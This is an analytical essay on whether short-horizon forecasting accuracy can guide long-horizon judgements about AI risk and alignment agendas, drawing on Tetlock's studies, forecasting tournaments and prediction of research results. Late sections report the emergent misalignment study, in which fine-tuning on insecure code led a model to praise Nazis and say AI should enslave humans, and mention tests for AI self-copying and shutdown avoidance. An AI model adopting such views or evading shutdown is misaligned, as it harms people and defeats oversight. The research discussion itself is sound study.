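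### Recoding the near misses

Iran never tested a nuclear weapon, but by 2022 many people thought it was close. When Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if Iran had acquired one between 2008 and 2022, the experts' lead grew slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

Changing an outcome from no to yes changes the penalty by 1 − 2p, where p is the probability given to yes, as with Casper's disputed verdict. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues report that experts had given Iran an average chance of 52% over 25 years and generalists 46%. The change lowers the experts' average penalty for that forecast by 0.04 and raises the generalists' by 0.08. Recoding a near miss as a yes always favours whoever gave it the higher probability, so it shows how much the ranking depends on that outcome but provides no new evidence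 of skill.

Recoding a success as a failure can matter more. Experts gave North Korea 72% and generalists 52%. If North Korea had stopped short of a test, the experts' penalty on that forecast would have risen by 0.44 and the generalists' by 0.04. The gap would have moved by 0.40 against the experts, more than three times as far as the Iranian case moved it in their favour. Tetlock's team asked colleagues how plausible it was that each of the three nuclear newcomers would have held back, but the colleagues judged only the alternative history for Iran even moderately plausible. These were informal judgements by people who knew what had happened.

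The researchers also imagined an arms race in which Iran, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya all acquired nuclear weapons, and found that the experts' lead shrank only to 0.36 standard deviations. In their later reply they were less confident. They warned that the lead would quickly disappear if proliferation spread through the Arab world and beyond, and that expertise would have been worth almost nothing if every country had been as hard to judge as Iran.

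Nuclear war would have worsened the experts' scores far more. In 1997 they gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the experts' Brier score for the war forecasts would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73, where lower is better.

### How accuracy fell with the horizon

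Tetlock's earlier results gave long-range forecasting a bad reputation. He and a co-author wrote in 2015 that expert accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out". The figures that Open Philanthropy reproduces from his 2005 book show a smaller decline. Experts' discrimination score fell from 0.027 on forecasts of one or two years to 0.021 on longer ones, mostly of three to five years.

In the 25-year study, the average Brier score rose by about 0.002 for each extra year of horizon in the nuclear forecasts and by 0.005 in the border forecasts. Over the 20 years between the shortest and longest horizons, that adds up to 0.04 and 0.10.

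Some of this rise is unrelated to skill. More events happen in 25 years than in five, which raises the base rate b and, with it, the uncertainty term in Murphy's split, b(1 − b). That term grew by about 0.08 for both subjects between the 5-year and 25-year horizons. The border experts' Brier score rose by 0.09, so they offset none of the added uncertainty. The proliferation experts' score rose by only 0.03, so they offset more than half of it.

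Another measure of discrimination shows the same pattern. It is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecaster scores 1. Between the 5-year and 25-year horizons, the proliferation experts' score fell from 0.98 to 0.97 and the generalists' from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

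Data from forecasting websites are mixed. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav found that forecasts on a given question improved as its end approached, on both Metaculus and PredictionBook. But forecasts were not clearly worse on questions with longer horizons. People choose which questions to ask and answer, and if they reserve long horizons for unlikely events, the low base rate alone will improve their Brier scores.

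### Short-range skill as a guide

Tetlock and colleagues also report that accuracy fell faster on the subject where experts had no early advantage. If this is a general rule, a funder could put more trust in the 25-year forecasts of people whose five-year forecasts are accurate. The study provides limited support for this idea.

The comparison covers only two subjects, which differ in many ways besides the experts' early performance. The experts' early advantage on proliferation also depends heavily on Pakistan, the only positive case at five years. In the 1997 round, the experts gave it an average chance of 58% and the generalists 38%. Pakistan's nuclear tests also settled the 10-year and 25-year forecasts, so anyone who was right about Pakistan over five years would almost certainly be right over 25. The short-range and long-range scores therefore partly measure the same thing.

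The study shows that one group beat another at each horizon. A funder would also want to know whether the best five-year forecasters within a group became its best 25-year forecasters, which this result does not show. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking accuracy on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, but says it is an open problem how to use these records to weight long-horizon forecasts. The 2022 tournament examined in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* allows a more direct comparison of short-run accuracy with long-run views.

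One thing that a funder can check without waiting is whether a person's forecasts fit together. If an event has a probability f of happening in each five-year period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening within T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

If the yearly chance of an event stays constant, a 20% chance in five years becomes 36% in ten years and 67% in 25. Most people who gave a chance of at least 10% over five years raised it by less than this for longer periods. The proliferation experts came closest to the constant-chance pattern, and Tetlock and colleagues suggest that coherent thinking and accuracy go together. But they found no significant link in their regression between expertise and how closely forecasts followed the pattern. A constant chance is also a doubtful assumption for a young research agenda. A researcher who says 20% over five years and 25% over 25 years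 may think that the agenda will either succeed soon or be abandoned.

For both nuclear and border questions, and at every horizon, the average of enough people's forecasts was more accurate than both the typical individual's forecast and the base rate, and the gain was largest at 25 years. Averaging doesn't require a track record, so a funder who can't tell which of eight advisers is best can still average all eight forecasts.

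### Countries compared with research agendas

Forecasters in 1997 could count how many countries had tested a nuclear bomb or changed their borders in the previous 25 years, but nobody has a comparable count of alignment agendas that achieved their goals. Muehlhauser noted the same problem with Open Philanthropy's forecasts about its grants. Staff wrote them quickly, often in vague terms, and usually without a clear base rate, which he thought was a reason to expect the forecasts to be less accurate than Tetlock's.

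Because change was slow, predicting the status quo also worked well. A forecast that no country would ever go nuclear would have earned a Brier score of 0.08 across all horizons. If successful alignment agendas are as rare as countries going nuclear, the ranking of forecasters will again depend on a few events.

It is less clear whether expertise would help more with agendas than it did with borders. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, whose commentary the 2024 reply summarises, argues that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are regular enough to learn but not obvious to everyone. To build a bomb, a government must take known technical steps and have a motive strong enough to outweigh sanctions and threats, whereas borders change for many different local reasons. Poast (2023) adds in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that generalists tend to underestimate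 how hard it is to build a nuclear weapon.

Alignment agendas are as technical as bomb-making, which should favour specialists, but no agenda has yet shown what it takes to align a superhuman system, whereas physicists had built working bombs long before 1988. Specialists may also know only part of the field they have to judge. The nine border experts had written about secession, civil war or border disputes, but they had to assess cases from Canada to Sudan. An interpretability researcher who ranks a dozen agendas also has to judge work outside their specialty.

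Forecasts of military technology might be a closer match. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) scored some of these forecasts and remarked that such long-term assessments barely exist. But Muehlhauser found that their study shared many of the weaknesses of the old forecasting exercises he reviewed.

Poast also questions whether forecasts should be scored on yes-or-no outcomes. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability after the Cold War, assuming that the NATO alliance would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, and the western and central European powers did not go back to war with each other. Poast nonetheless concludes that the forecast was quite accurate. A strict scorer would void it, because NATO did not dissolve and nobody can know what Europe would have done without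 it. Leike's targets for Superalignment were also conditional, and a conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition is never met, even after 25 years.

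## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same people answered short-run and long-run questions, so the results could eventually show whether those with the best short-run scores are also more accurate about the long run. That comparison isn't possible yet because only some of the short-run outcomes are known, and none of the long-run ones.

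The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, who had earned that title through their accuracy in earlier tournaments, and 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about threats to humanity up to 2100.

The specialists and superforecasters had four months to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group moved the other much, and that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. A track record might still show who was right. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* summarises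 how the participants did.

### Scores on the first 38 questions

The most accurate group outscored the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, and the difference was not statistically significant. If scores follow a normal curve with the same spread in each group, a typical member of the most accurate group would rank at the 57th percentile of the least accurate group. A funder could therefore infer very little about someone's accuracy from the group they belonged to.

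This does not prove that the groups are equally good. A comparison of 80 people with 89 has 80% power only when the true gap is about 0.43 standard deviations or more. Everyone also faced the same 38 questions, so a different set might have raised or lowered a whole group's score.

The scores distinguished participants from a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both.

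The median of the participants' forecasts beat their individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There was weak evidence that the median also beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend. As in the 25-year study, combining forecasts was safer than relying on a single forecaster.

### Four surprises about AI

The forecasts about AI were much less accurate. Participants had predicted how language models would score on MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long passages). They had also predicted when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

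| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

If these were four yes-or-no claims and each group were a single forecaster, the superforecasters' Brier score would be 0.82 and the experts' 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The experts were still clearly less wrong, and multiplying the ratios in the last column gives odds of 65 to 1 in their favour. That seems like strong evidence that they understood AI better.

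All four questions resolved in favor of rapid progress, which is one reason to distrust that figure. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have scored 0.01 on them by giving every piece of rapid progress a 90% chance. Expecting rapid progress worked less well on the climate questions. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

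The AI and climate specialists both expected faster progress in their own fields than the superforecasters did. This made the AI specialists more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the climate specialists less accurate on climate technology. Specialists may be optimistic about the technology they work on, in which case the AI specialists did better partly because AI happened to advance quickly.

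The gold medal also depended on choices made after 2022. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans*, a three-person OpenAI team decided only a few months before the 2025 competition to train a model that could work on proofs for hours. Its experimental model then earned a gold-medal score with no outside aids.

### One unknown behind many questions

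A more serious problem with the odds of 65 to 1 is that the four questions are not independent. They all depend on how fast AI improves, so a forecaster who underestimated that speed in 2022 would probably have been too low on all four.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, found the same pattern when he reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem,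 in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Todd's forecasts were higher than most but still too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year early.

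Todd's explanation shows how one unknown can affect a whole record. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd often set his forecasts about halfway between the faster trend and the older one. The faster trend continued, so many of his forecasts were too low for the same reason.

Suppose, for example, that AI is equally likely to follow a fast trend or a slow one. Each of ten claims has an 80% chance of coming true on the fast trend and a 20% chance on the slow one, so the right forecast for every claim is 50%. An optimist says 70% for all ten and a pessimist says 30%, so they are equally wrong. If the trend is fast, the optimist gets the better Brier score 97% of the time. The pessimist does equally often if it is slow. The winner depends almost entirely on which trend AI follows, so the ten claims amount to little more than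 one test.

These claims have a pairwise correlation of 0.36, which gives them an effective sample size of 2.4. Adding more claims of the same kind could never raise it to three. The four AI questions in the tournament may have been even more strongly correlated. If together they carried only as much information as one typical question, the odds in the experts' favour would fall from 65:1 to about 3:1.

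Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now. He also thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

Forecasts over shorter periods were also better. Fast and slow trends have less time to diverge over a single year. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 points too low.

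Funders of alignment research should also consider that a forecaster can be right about the speed of AI progress without having any idea which alignment method will work. Accurate forecasts of speed are still useful because they indicate how soon developers will need a working method, and an agenda that needs fifteen years is a poor bet if powerful AI arrives in five.

### A correlation near zero

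The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the participants who scored best on the 38 questions estimated long-run risks differently from the others. The correlations between short-run accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are most credible.

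It would be easy to read this as proof that short-run skill is irrelevant to long-run judgement, but an unreliable score can hide a real relationship. If luck makes up much of each person's score, the score will correlate only weakly with anything else, even when the underlying skill correlates strongly. This effect is called attenuation, and the usual formula for it is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

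Here R₁ is the reliability of the short-run score and R₂ is the reliability of the long-run estimate, meaning how closely people's answers would match if someone asked them again. Suppose the true correlation between skill and estimated risk is −0.3, so that better forecasters tend to be less worried. Let R₁ be 0.5, in between the values from the Good Judgment Project's split halves and from its successive seasons, and let R₂ be 0.8. The observed correlation would then average

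−0.3 × √(0.5 × 0.8) = −0.19

With 169 participants, a study would fail to find a significant correlation about 30% of the time, even though a real one existed.

The same formula shows how much a result of zero can rule out. With 169 people, an observed correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.15 to 0.15. Dividing both limits by √0.4, or about 0.63, widens the interval to about −0.24 to 0.24. A strong relationship is therefore unlikely, but better forecasters could still be somewhat more or less worried than the rest. Even a correlation of 0.24 would explain only about 6% of the variation in people's risk estimates, too little for a funder to use in deciding whom to believe.

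The correlation could also be zero even if short-run skill carried over perfectly to long-run questions. Suppose the true risk is 5%. The skilled forecasters all say between 4% and 6%, while half of the unskilled ones say 1% and the other half say 9%. Both groups average 5%, so skill and estimated risk are uncorrelated, yet the skilled forecasters are much closer to the truth. To find this pattern, an analyst would have to check whether the accurate forecasters agree more with one another. The institute's chart compares the median estimates of four groups, sorted by accuracy, and medians don't show how much the forecasters in each group agree.

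The dependence between questions also makes the correction for attenuation less trustworthy. To estimate R₁, an analyst might split the 38 questions at random and compare people's scores on the two halves. But if AI progress is fast, the optimists will do well on the AI questions in both halves. The score will look reliable, although part of what it measures is whether each person happened to guess right about the pace of AI progress. The formula would then correct for too little luck.

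Combining questions from different subjects could also hide a relationship between accuracy and concern about AI. The experts gave better forecasts than the superforecasters about AI and worse ones about climate technology, and specialists were also more worried about AI in the long run. Greater concern might therefore go with higher accuracy on AI questions and lower accuracy on climate technology questions, which could bring the overall correlation close to zero. A separate correlation for AI would also be weak evidence, because there were so few AI questions and the same trend drove all of them.

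### Rival views that predict the same near future

More questions and better statistics would not help if people with opposite long-run views made the same short-run forecasts. In an exchange on LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that he and Paul Christiano were roughly in this position. In Yudkowsky's account, the world looks normal until things suddenly go very wrong, while in Christiano's, the changes are smooth throughout. Both would forecast the next few years by extending current trends.

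Christiano replied that he and Yudkowsky probably disagreed about the near future in many ways, but that if they agreed, Yudkowsky should not say in five years that the world had turned out as he predicted. This rule is fair and applies to both of them.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one event on which they differed. In early 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano's estimate was close to the tournament experts' 8.6%. He offered Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit if an AI won gold, which corresponds to doubling the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* compared these bits to the play money people win on the forecasting site Manifold, which could be used to weight how seriously to take each person.

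The gold medal came in July 2025, which moved the odds towards Yudkowsky by one bit, a factor of two. If no AI had won, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Either outcome would mainly have been evidence about the speed of progress in mathematics, and little evidence about whether a future AI would go wrong suddenly or gradually, or which alignment agenda might prevent that.

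Karger and colleagues found a similar pattern among the tournament's participants. Those who were strongly convinced of the risk from AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Yudkowsky's account would explain this, since a theory of sudden disaster can imply that the next few years will be ordinary. Karger and colleagues prefer the explanation that people look more freely for evidence to confirm their views when the outcome is less likely to embarrass them. Short-run scores cannot decide between these explanations, because both are consistent with unremarkable short-run forecasts.

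### A search for better questions

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Each side looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would most change its estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Most of the questions would be settled by 2030.

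The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly converged. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants attributed their changes to something other than the project. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said that politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

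The remaining gap looks even larger in terms of odds. A 20% chance is odds of 4 to 1 against, and a 0.12% chance is about 832 to 1 against, a difference of a factor of 208. A sceptic would need nearly eight independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the bit that Yudkowsky won from Christiano, to move from the lower estimate to the higher one.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

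A short calculation shows why even a good question closes so little of the gap. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the worried side and the sceptics give to a "yes". Let m₁ and m₂ be how many points higher each side's estimate of catastrophe would be after a "yes" than after a "no". If the true chance of a "yes" is halfway between p₁ and p₂, the expected narrowing is

½ × (p₁ − p₂) × (m₁ + m₂)

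Suppose the worried side gives the event a 40% chance and the sceptics give it 20%. The worried side's forecast would be 9.5 points higher after a "yes" than after a "no". The sceptics' would be only 0.5 points higher, partly because a "no" can hardly lower it from 0.12%. The expected narrowing is ½ × 0.2 × 10, or one point, which is about 5% of the gap. A "no" would cut the gap from about 20 points to 16, but a "yes" would widen it to 25, because the worried side's forecast would rise much more than the sceptics'.

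If both sides give the event the same probability (p₁ = p₂), the expected narrowing of their disagreement is zero, however much the answer matters to them. A useful crux is an event that matters to people's long-run views and whose likelihood they already disagree about, so people with rival views who expect the same near future don't have one.

Each side found questions whose answers would considerably change its own estimates. The institute describes one with a 20% chance of a "yes", which would lower a worried participant's estimate from 25% to 6.2%, while a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. But the two sides' best questions were mostly different. The worried group's often concerned alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Good news from an alignment agenda might therefore reassure people who are already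 worried without changing the sceptics' views.

The institute also found that progress in many AI capabilities, one of the most commonly discussed topics, did not seem to be a strong crux. Questions about test scores were easy to settle by 2025, but neither side thought such results would change its mind very much. This weakens the case for using the tournament's AI questions to choose between long-run views.

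Part of the disagreement was about timing and definitions. The institute counted only human extinction or a near-total and lasting collapse as an existential catastrophe. One reader of its summary thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. When the question covered a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the worried group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Both sides expected AI to outperform people at most economically relevant work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

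### The case for milestone tournaments

Despite these results, there is still a serious case for using short-run accuracy to choose long-run advisers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published in April 2026 by the research organisation RAND, argues that nobody can build a track record of forecasting the arrival of human-level AI, because it will happen only once. It proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones that are 6 to 24 months away. Organisers would use each participant's accuracy to weight their longer-range forecasts. The review cites the US intelligence tournament of 2011 to 2015, which identified people and methods that did substantially better than simple baselines.

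Some evidence suggests that such tournaments would detect lasting differences. The review describes an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. The 2022 tournament and Todd's review also found their forecasts too low. A funder who noticed this in 2022 and gave more weight to AI researchers' forecasts would have had better forecasts of AI progress in 2025.

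These three results are weaker support than they seem, though, because they all come from the same few years of rapid progress. If AI had stalled in 2023, superforecasters might now look more accurate than the researchers. According to the review, someone who is well calibrated about next year's test scores may be poorly calibrated about when AI will match human abilities in general, and there is no empirical basis yet for weighing expertise in AI against expertise in forecasting.

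If the questions all depend on the same trend, organisers would gain far more from making them less alike than from adding more. With 100 questions, cutting the correlation between outcomes from 0.2 to 0.02 would raise the effective sample size from about five to about 34.

Organisers could avoid giving optimists about AI an automatic advantage by asking which of two alignment methods will do better on the same model, rather than whether any model will reach a certain score by a certain date. Faster progress would not obviously favour either method. These questions would also be closer to the choice that a funder of alignment agendas has to make.

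The review acknowledges that if human-level AI arrives within a few years, it could come before anyone can use the tournaments' results. It argues that the tournaments are still worth building, because creating forecasting infrastructure that turns out to be unnecessary would be a much smaller mistake than neglecting it. That is a good argument for collecting the data, but it does not justify using the resulting weights for forecasts decades ahead, where nobody has yet shown that they help.

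### The questions that settle in 2030

The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use them to test whether people who were accurate over the first three years are also accurate over five to eight years. The 25-year study lacked this comparison between individuals. If the underlying skills at the two horizons have a correlation of 0.5 and each set of scores has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would average 0.25. With 169 people, the institute would have about a 90% chance of detecting it.

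A positive correlation could come from one lucky or well-judged opinion about AI rather than a general forecasting skill. If AI keeps improving quickly until 2030, people who were optimistic about it in 2022 will score well on both sets of questions. The institute could reduce this problem by calculating the correlation separately for subjects unrelated to AI, such as global temperature and public health emergencies. If accurate forecasters stayed accurate on those subjects too, the case for a general skill would be much stronger.

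Some questions will be very informative only if the less likely outcome occurs. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would multiply the odds in the experts' favour by nine, while a "no" would shift them towards the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09. The answer depends on one man's opinion, but the question names a judge, which OpenAI's alignment target did not.

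Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration will also resolve in 2030. They should show whether the worried group or the sceptics forecast AI more accurately over seven years. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far anyone should trust the more accurate group's estimate for 2100 as a result. It also does not know how closely the questions are correlated. If a test finds that an AI can avoid shutdown, several other warning signs may well appear at about the same time. Ten questions that would each close 5% of the gap between the groups on their own could therefore close much less than half of it together.

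## Predicting the results of experiments as a short-horizon test

An alignment experiment may take a few weeks, while the agenda it belongs to may take ten years or more. Questions about what an experiment will find are therefore the most practical proxy questions (questions that resolve soon and stand in for ones that resolve late). They are also more relevant to a funder's decision than questions about exam scores or the price of hydrogen.

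### A result that surprised the field

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, for example praising Nazi ideology or claiming that AI should enslave humans, an effect the team named emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

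Jan Betley recounts in *Finding Emergent Misalignment* that he and his colleagues found the effect largely by luck. He wanted to know whether a model trained on insecure code could tell that it wrote such code, and he also asked it how aligned it was with human values. It gave itself a low rating, so a colleague suggested more questions. One of these, in its final wording, gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would have had a 60% chance of seeing no misaligned answers.

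Before releasing the paper, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Owain Evans, who supervised the work, said when he announced the findings that respondents read a long list of real and other plausible results and rated how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans told 80,000 Hours that this was a "little survey", but did not say there how many people had answered. He also said he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes the survey more formally, as a pre-registered one of experts who failed to predict the result.

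Like Nanda's "high chance", a rating of surprise is hard to score because it gives no probability. A result can also surprise someone who understands the subject well. If twenty results are equally likely and only one can happen, whichever happens had a 5% chance. The invented results on the list help with this, because a researcher with insight should on average find them more surprising than the real ones.

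People are more likely to survey researchers about an experiment when its result has already surprised them, and this can make good forecasters look bad. Suppose a calibrated researcher gives a 5% chance to each of 100 odd results, and five of them happen. Her Brier score over all 100 is an excellent 0.0475. If colleagues survey her only about the five that happened, her score is 0.90.

The survey is even less useful for choosing between researchers. If two of them each gave the effect a 5% chance, its discovery is no reason to prefer one over the other. The results also came from one line of work, so anyone who expected the main effect would probably have expected several of the others.

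The survey is more valuable as evidence about the field as a whole, because people soon forget what they used to expect. The *Peer Review File* that Nature published with the article shows how quickly people come to disagree about whether a result was expected. One referee called the main finding very surprising, while another thought it "readily explicable" from earlier work, including research on how models refuse requests. The authors replied that refusing harmful requests differs from volunteering harmful answers to harmless ones, and that experienced researchers had been surprised. The second referee may be right that earlier work explains the effect, but that is much easier to say afterwards. Giving the effect a 60% probability beforehand would have been an impressive forecast.

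A better survey would have asked for probabilities and included the follow-up experiments. One popular hypothesis was that the effect depended on post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw model into an assistant. Anyone who believed this should have given a low probability to finding the effect in a raw model, but Betley and colleagues found it there. They also found that the effect did not appear when users in the training data had asked for insecure code, for example for teaching. Rival explanations imply different results for experiments like these, so forecasts of them could have shown whose explanation was better.

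### Choosing the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used questions with clear answers. Forecasters were given two methods compared in the same conference paper, such as two ways of tricking a model into breaking its rules, and had to say which won on more of the paper's benchmarks. The researchers left out ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

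To compare people with AI, the researchers chose 45 pairs from five topics, including alignment, and recruited 25 experts, five for each topic. About two thirds of the experts had published on their topic. The experts spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. The AI system was a version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on 6,000 older pairs and connected to a paper search tool.

| Forecaster | Pairs correct | Accuracy | 95% range |
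|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 of 45 | 48.9% | 34% to 64% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 of 45 | 60.0% | 46% to 74% |
| Trained AI system | 29 of 45 | 64.4% | 50% to 78% |

The ranges are wide because 45 is a small sample. For someone who is right half the time, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/45), or 0.075, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 15 percentage points either way. So the experts' vote could be considerably better or worse than a coin toss.

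The AI system beat the experts' vote by seven pairs. If the system alone was right on 15 pairs and the experts alone on 8, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 21% of the time. There is little doubt that the system has skill, since it got 77% of all 1,585 test pairs right, with a margin of error of two points. The size of its lead over the experts is much less certain.

Still, the vote does rule out some high estimates of the experts' accuracy. If each of the five were independently right 60% of the time, their majority would be right 68% of the time, or on about 31 of the 45 pairs. It was right on 22, which would be very unlikely at that accuracy. If each were right 55% of the time, the majority would be right on about 27 pairs on average, and a result of 22 would not be unusual.

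Luck alone could easily explain the 60% for the best experts, so it doesn't show that some people are good at this. Wen and colleagues picked the best person on each topic using the same pairs that they then scored. If five people judged nine pairs by tossing coins, the best of them would get about 69% right on average. The experts agreed with one another a little more than they would by chance, which lowers that figure only slightly.

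The comparison with untrained models has a different flaw. Models such as o3 did about as well as random guessing, but the researchers gave each model every pair twice, in both orders, and counted it as wrong if its answer changed. They did not apply this rule to the human experts. A model that answered consistently on 70% of pairs, and was right on three quarters of those, would score only 52.5%.

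We can learn almost nothing about alignment from these results. Each topic had between 6 and 12 pairs, so the margin of error for one topic is at least 28 points. The pairs also come from published papers and are about benchmark scores, while a funder wants to know whether a whole line of work will make advanced AI safer.

But the format makes it much easier to collect enough forecasts. To have an 80% chance of showing that a researcher who is right 60% of the time is better than chance, an organiser would need about 194 independent pairs. At nine minutes each, that is 29 hours of work. In the earlier calculation, with two settled claims a year, it took 28 years to show that someone was better than a rival who says 50% to everything. Telling a 60% researcher from a 55% researcher would take about 1,500 pairs per researcher, or nearly six weeks of full-time work for each.

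### Larger tests and different skills

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (May 2026), Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan made 11,488 pairs of methods from 724 public leaderboards. They trained a small model on most of the pairs and tested it on 869. The model picked the better method 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

The usual margin of error for 869 pairs is under three points, but these pairs are not independent. Ten methods on one leaderboard can form 45 pairs, and the results of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking determine the other 36. A forecaster who badly misjudges one method may also get all nine of its pairs wrong. The effective sample size is therefore well below 869, though probably still much larger than 45.

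The main test was not quite a test of forecasting either, because the model learned from papers as recent as those it had to judge. Mule and colleagues had divided the methods between training and testing within each period. They also tested the model on leaderboard results from 2024 onwards in other fields, such as speech synthesis, and report that some of its skill carried over. Testing alignment researchers this way would require unpublished results, because the researchers may have read the published papers. Wen and colleagues tested their system on 35 unpublished ideas, and it was right 63.6% of the time.

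*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measures a related skill. It defines research taste as the ability to choose problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and it tests the last two. Forecasters in the studies above give only one answer, whereas in TasteVal a person or model proposes an experiment, a separate AI agent runs it, and the proposer uses the result to plan the next one. TasteVal has eight tasks, including one kind in which the goal is to make a model resist hostile prompts.

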